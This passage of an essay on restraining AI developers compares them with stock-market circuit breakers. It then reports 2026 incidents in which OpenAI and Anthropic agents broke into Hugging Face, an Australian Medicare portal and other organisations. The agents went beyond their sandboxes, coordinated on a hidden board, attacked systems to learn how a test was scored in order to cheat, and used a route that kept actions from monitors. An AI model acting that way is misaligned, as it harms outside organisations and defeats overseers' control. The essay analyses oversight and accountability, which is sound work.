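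US exchanges first introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, after October 1987, when computerised selling contributed to a fall of nearly 23% in one day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as a curb that followed the 2010 crash. The existing market-wide breakers didn't trigger in that crash because the market hadn't fallen far enough, so regulators added halts for individual shares. Under the current rules, all American share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

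Circuit breakers outlasted human approval of trades because they stop every competitor at once. A trading firm that paused on its own would lose business to its rivals, but no firm gains an advantage when the whole exchange pauses. Circuit breakers are also a form of human oversight, since people set the thresholds beforehand and can use the pause to work out what is happening.

Whether a pause helps still depends on how and where it is used. China introduced stock market circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after traders who feared a halt rushed to sell before it came. A pause also works better in a stock market than in many other places, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades.

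Trading firms have a strong financial reason to control their software, but it hasn't always been enough. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The company had to accept a rescue, and a competitor took it over within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of market discipline, but it came too late to make Knight Capital careful.

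### Anthropic's promise to pause

Cruise needed a permit and stock traders need an exchange, but the companies that develop the most advanced AI have been bound mainly by their own promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also considered some of the strongest safeguards too hard for a company to achieve alone. The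 new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

A company whose founders were unusually worried about AI gave up a safety commitment and cited competition as the reason, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predicted. The company's reasoning is fairly strong, because a pause makes nobody safer if it only sends customers to a less careful company. But every developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that they all pause.

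The change doesn't prove that competition prevents every pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspended some of its work on models that summer after its agents broke into another company's systems. But stopping after an accident is easier to justify to investors and staff than stopping to prevent one. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". If competitors slowed down together, none would need to fear falling behind by being careful.

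### What the two sides have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident that AI is easy to control. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, didn't "even seem particularly hard". In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves repeatedly.

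Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says both groups agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their own framework will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans is in use within a decade.

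Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose strict limits on what AI companies can release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued in May 2026 that such limits would be costly and would soon fail, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences. But they acknowledged that slow adoption of AI by organisations doesn't hold back attackers. The commercial penalty for careless AI doesn't deter attackers either, since they aren't trying to keep customers.

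By September 2026, AI agents had escaped their developers' control in several incidents. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* stated that controlling agents "is not a solved problem". It called for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for standards for how AI companies run themselves, to end the industry's "move fast and break things" attitude. It still expressed cautious optimism that control could keep up with AI's abilities if companies and governments invested enough in it.

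This is consistent with their view that regulation should act where the market doesn't. But it is awkward for their claim that market forces will lead companies to take most of the necessary precautions. They say known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, yet the company responsible, one of the richest and best informed in the industry, hadn't taken adequate precautions.

Kulveit and colleagues admitted from the start that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. Kulveit answered some common objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When he says that the economy may stop serving people, critics often reply that governments will step in. When he says that governments may stop serving people too, the critics point to another institution. He thinks these replies only move the problem elsewhere, and he is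 also unimpressed by the hope that future AI will solve it.

He is right not to assume that any institution is safe just because another might rescue it. But an institution that still works can restrain another. Regulators added new trading halts long after humans had stopped approving trades, and they could do so because the trades passed through exchanges they already supervised.

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the stock exchange, and Hadfield proposes creating something like one. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose how they trained and tested them. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would also face penalties, so suspending a model's registration could quickly cut it off from its customers. Registration would give officials a way to stop a dangerous model, though it wouldn't itself set any safety standard. Every developer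 that wanted to sell in the country would face the same requirement.

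## What restrained the AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. At the time, the United States had no register like the one Hadfield proposes. Large majorities were telling pollsters that AI must stay under human control, so the break-ins are a fair test of whether public demand restrains misbehaviour. They are also well documented, because both companies published accounts, outside researchers examined one case, and the Australian government released its internal e-mails about another at a senator's request.

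None of these agents was in a product on sale. The companies were training or testing them, often with safeguards switched off so that testers could see what the models could do. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI trained research models in May and June that it didn't plan to release. It ran them as separate agents, many of which were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. The security team's repair also wiped the messages, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know agents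 had been using the service to communicate, and testing resumed.

By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new board. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what happened next. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

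The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. The attack didn't help them cheat. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, because OpenAI wasn't running the extra check they were trying to get around.

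A few agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning, then left the board. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs like these, but it wasn't running during this test.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. They had also attacked the company's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of one computer cluster. An alert that day led staff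 to start shutting the tests down. On 20 July staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases and found that on 19 June an agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't get the data legitimately, it found a way into non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no sign that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

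Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from the government's e-mails. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it e-mailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the message the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the flaw. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the incident on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

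OpenAI's first notice, sent by e-mail, also understated what had happened. It said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the responsible minister. In its later apology, OpenAI said the agent had retrieved credentials (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026).

The government wasn't in a hurry to tell the public either. Officials rated the incident "low impact", and the one leading the technical response planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the government's agreement. A minister's staff had noticed news reports that OpenAI now promised to disclose such incidents within six or twelve business days, and they worried that it would disclose this one before the government did.

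### Anthropic's three break-ins

Anthropic began checking its own test records on 23 July, after reading about OpenAI's. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company told the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three hadn't noticed the break-ins, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

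The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A contractor's test environment should have been cut off from the internet, but somebody had misconfigured it, and the models proceeded as if the real systems were part of the exercise. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic urged other developers to check their records too.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
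|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June | From April |
| Developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 23–24 July |
| Developer told the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public found out | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Break-in to developer's knowledge | 9 days | Up to 54 days | About 3 months |
| Developer's knowledge to notice | 1 day at most | At least 29 days | 3–4 days |
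| Break-in to public knowledge | 5 days | 97 days | 3–4 months |

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI look better than it should, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents misbehaving in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert. In the Medicare case, the flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 34 of those days. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

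These cases are also only a selection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What the companies stopped

As soon as OpenAI understood the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most capable research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work restart in stages. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning* (training a model by rewarding results) on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Eight days later it still hadn't started that run, though smaller runs had continued throughout.

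Pausing reinforcement learning was sensible, because this training probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

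OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Software now examines agents' actions and reasoning, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's own posts, the pause is left to staff and fully automatic shutdown is a goal, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. A pause within an hour would be far better than the eight days it took in July. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

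OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this attack, and the next attack may look different.

On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks the public may well have thought that training was still on hold.

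Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. It found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

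On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision restrained the model's use as well as its misbehaviour, before any customer had access to it.

### Who was asking them to slow down?

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. AI company employees called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In mid-August Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the phrase means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies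 coordinate their pace and that countries cooperate.

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three proposals, admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. A company can do this without anyone else's consent, but the other two proposals depend on competitors and governments. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

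Officials were slower to respond. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in early September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A committee of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to tell people because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to tell them sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

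### What made the companies stop?

OpenAI's first pause came weeks before Hawley's inquiry and before anyone in the Australian government had heard about the Medicare incident, so neither the inquiry nor the Australian outcry caused it. The second pause began on 20 September, four days before Albanese spoke, so the outcry didn't cause that one either. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The investigation could therefore have made the company more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

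The developers' own monitoring and tests were most likely the immediate cause of the restraint. An internal alert ended the July attack on OpenAI's systems, a search of old records found the Medicare break-in, and internal tests exposed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the attack and signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work from early April. That was well before Anthropic knew about any break-in.

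But these checks often failed until somebody outside the company noticed a problem. Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits, and it searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI searched its own only after Hugging Face had publicly reported being attacked. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI would presumably still have discovered the agents in its own systems on 19 July, but might not have learned where else they had been.

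Publicity may also explain why OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day but took a month to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already gone public and told the police, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet, whereas nobody in Australia suspected anything. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the July attack was much larger and Hugging Face needed to know urgently. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it told its victims within four days although two of them had noticed nothing. But it did so in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, when journalists were already asking about AI agents.

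The evidence for staff pressure is weaker. In explaining the August pause, OpenAI mentioned the attack and Astra's abilities, but not employees' demands. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. In May, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' messages, but the information never reached the people who could have acted on it.

The effect of the tests can't be separated from that of commercial and legal risk. A company that finds its new model straying outside its instructions has several reasons not to sell it: a customer's agent might attack a stranger, the stranger might sue, and newspapers would report it. The test showed OpenAI that GPT-6.1 Astra was a risk, but the result doesn't show which of these consequences the company feared most. Public demand for control contributes to all of them because it makes a scandal more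 damaging, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Brakes that the driver controls

An optimist can say that the system worked, though untidily. Two fierce competitors stopped some of their most valuable work, which is more than one would expect if competition always removed restraint. OpenAI accepted delays, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search for further incidents. It also seems to have learned to respond faster. In July its agents had been inside other companies' systems for days before anyone at OpenAI knew, but in September it contained the model and began a general pause on the day of the incident. It also let METR's researchers read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which companies in most industries would not allow after an accident.

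A pessimist would reply that all these steps came after a break-in, and that the companies chose each of them and could undo it. OpenAI decided what to pause, for how long, and when to tell the public that it had started again. It set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the company's own handling of the incident and its planned fixes, and it had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming. But its researchers acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting them had affected some of their judgements in drafting the report.

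The pessimist has the better case on prevention. California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits partly because the company hadn't been open about an accident, and Cruise could not decide for itself when to return. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a break-in and apologised, but it needed no regulator's approval to resume training on 1 October. The voluntary White House accord signed two days earlier didn't change that.

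Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting duty would have helped with only part of the delay, because OpenAI couldn't have reported the incident before noticing it. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's e-mail had passed before the company had a record of the incident.
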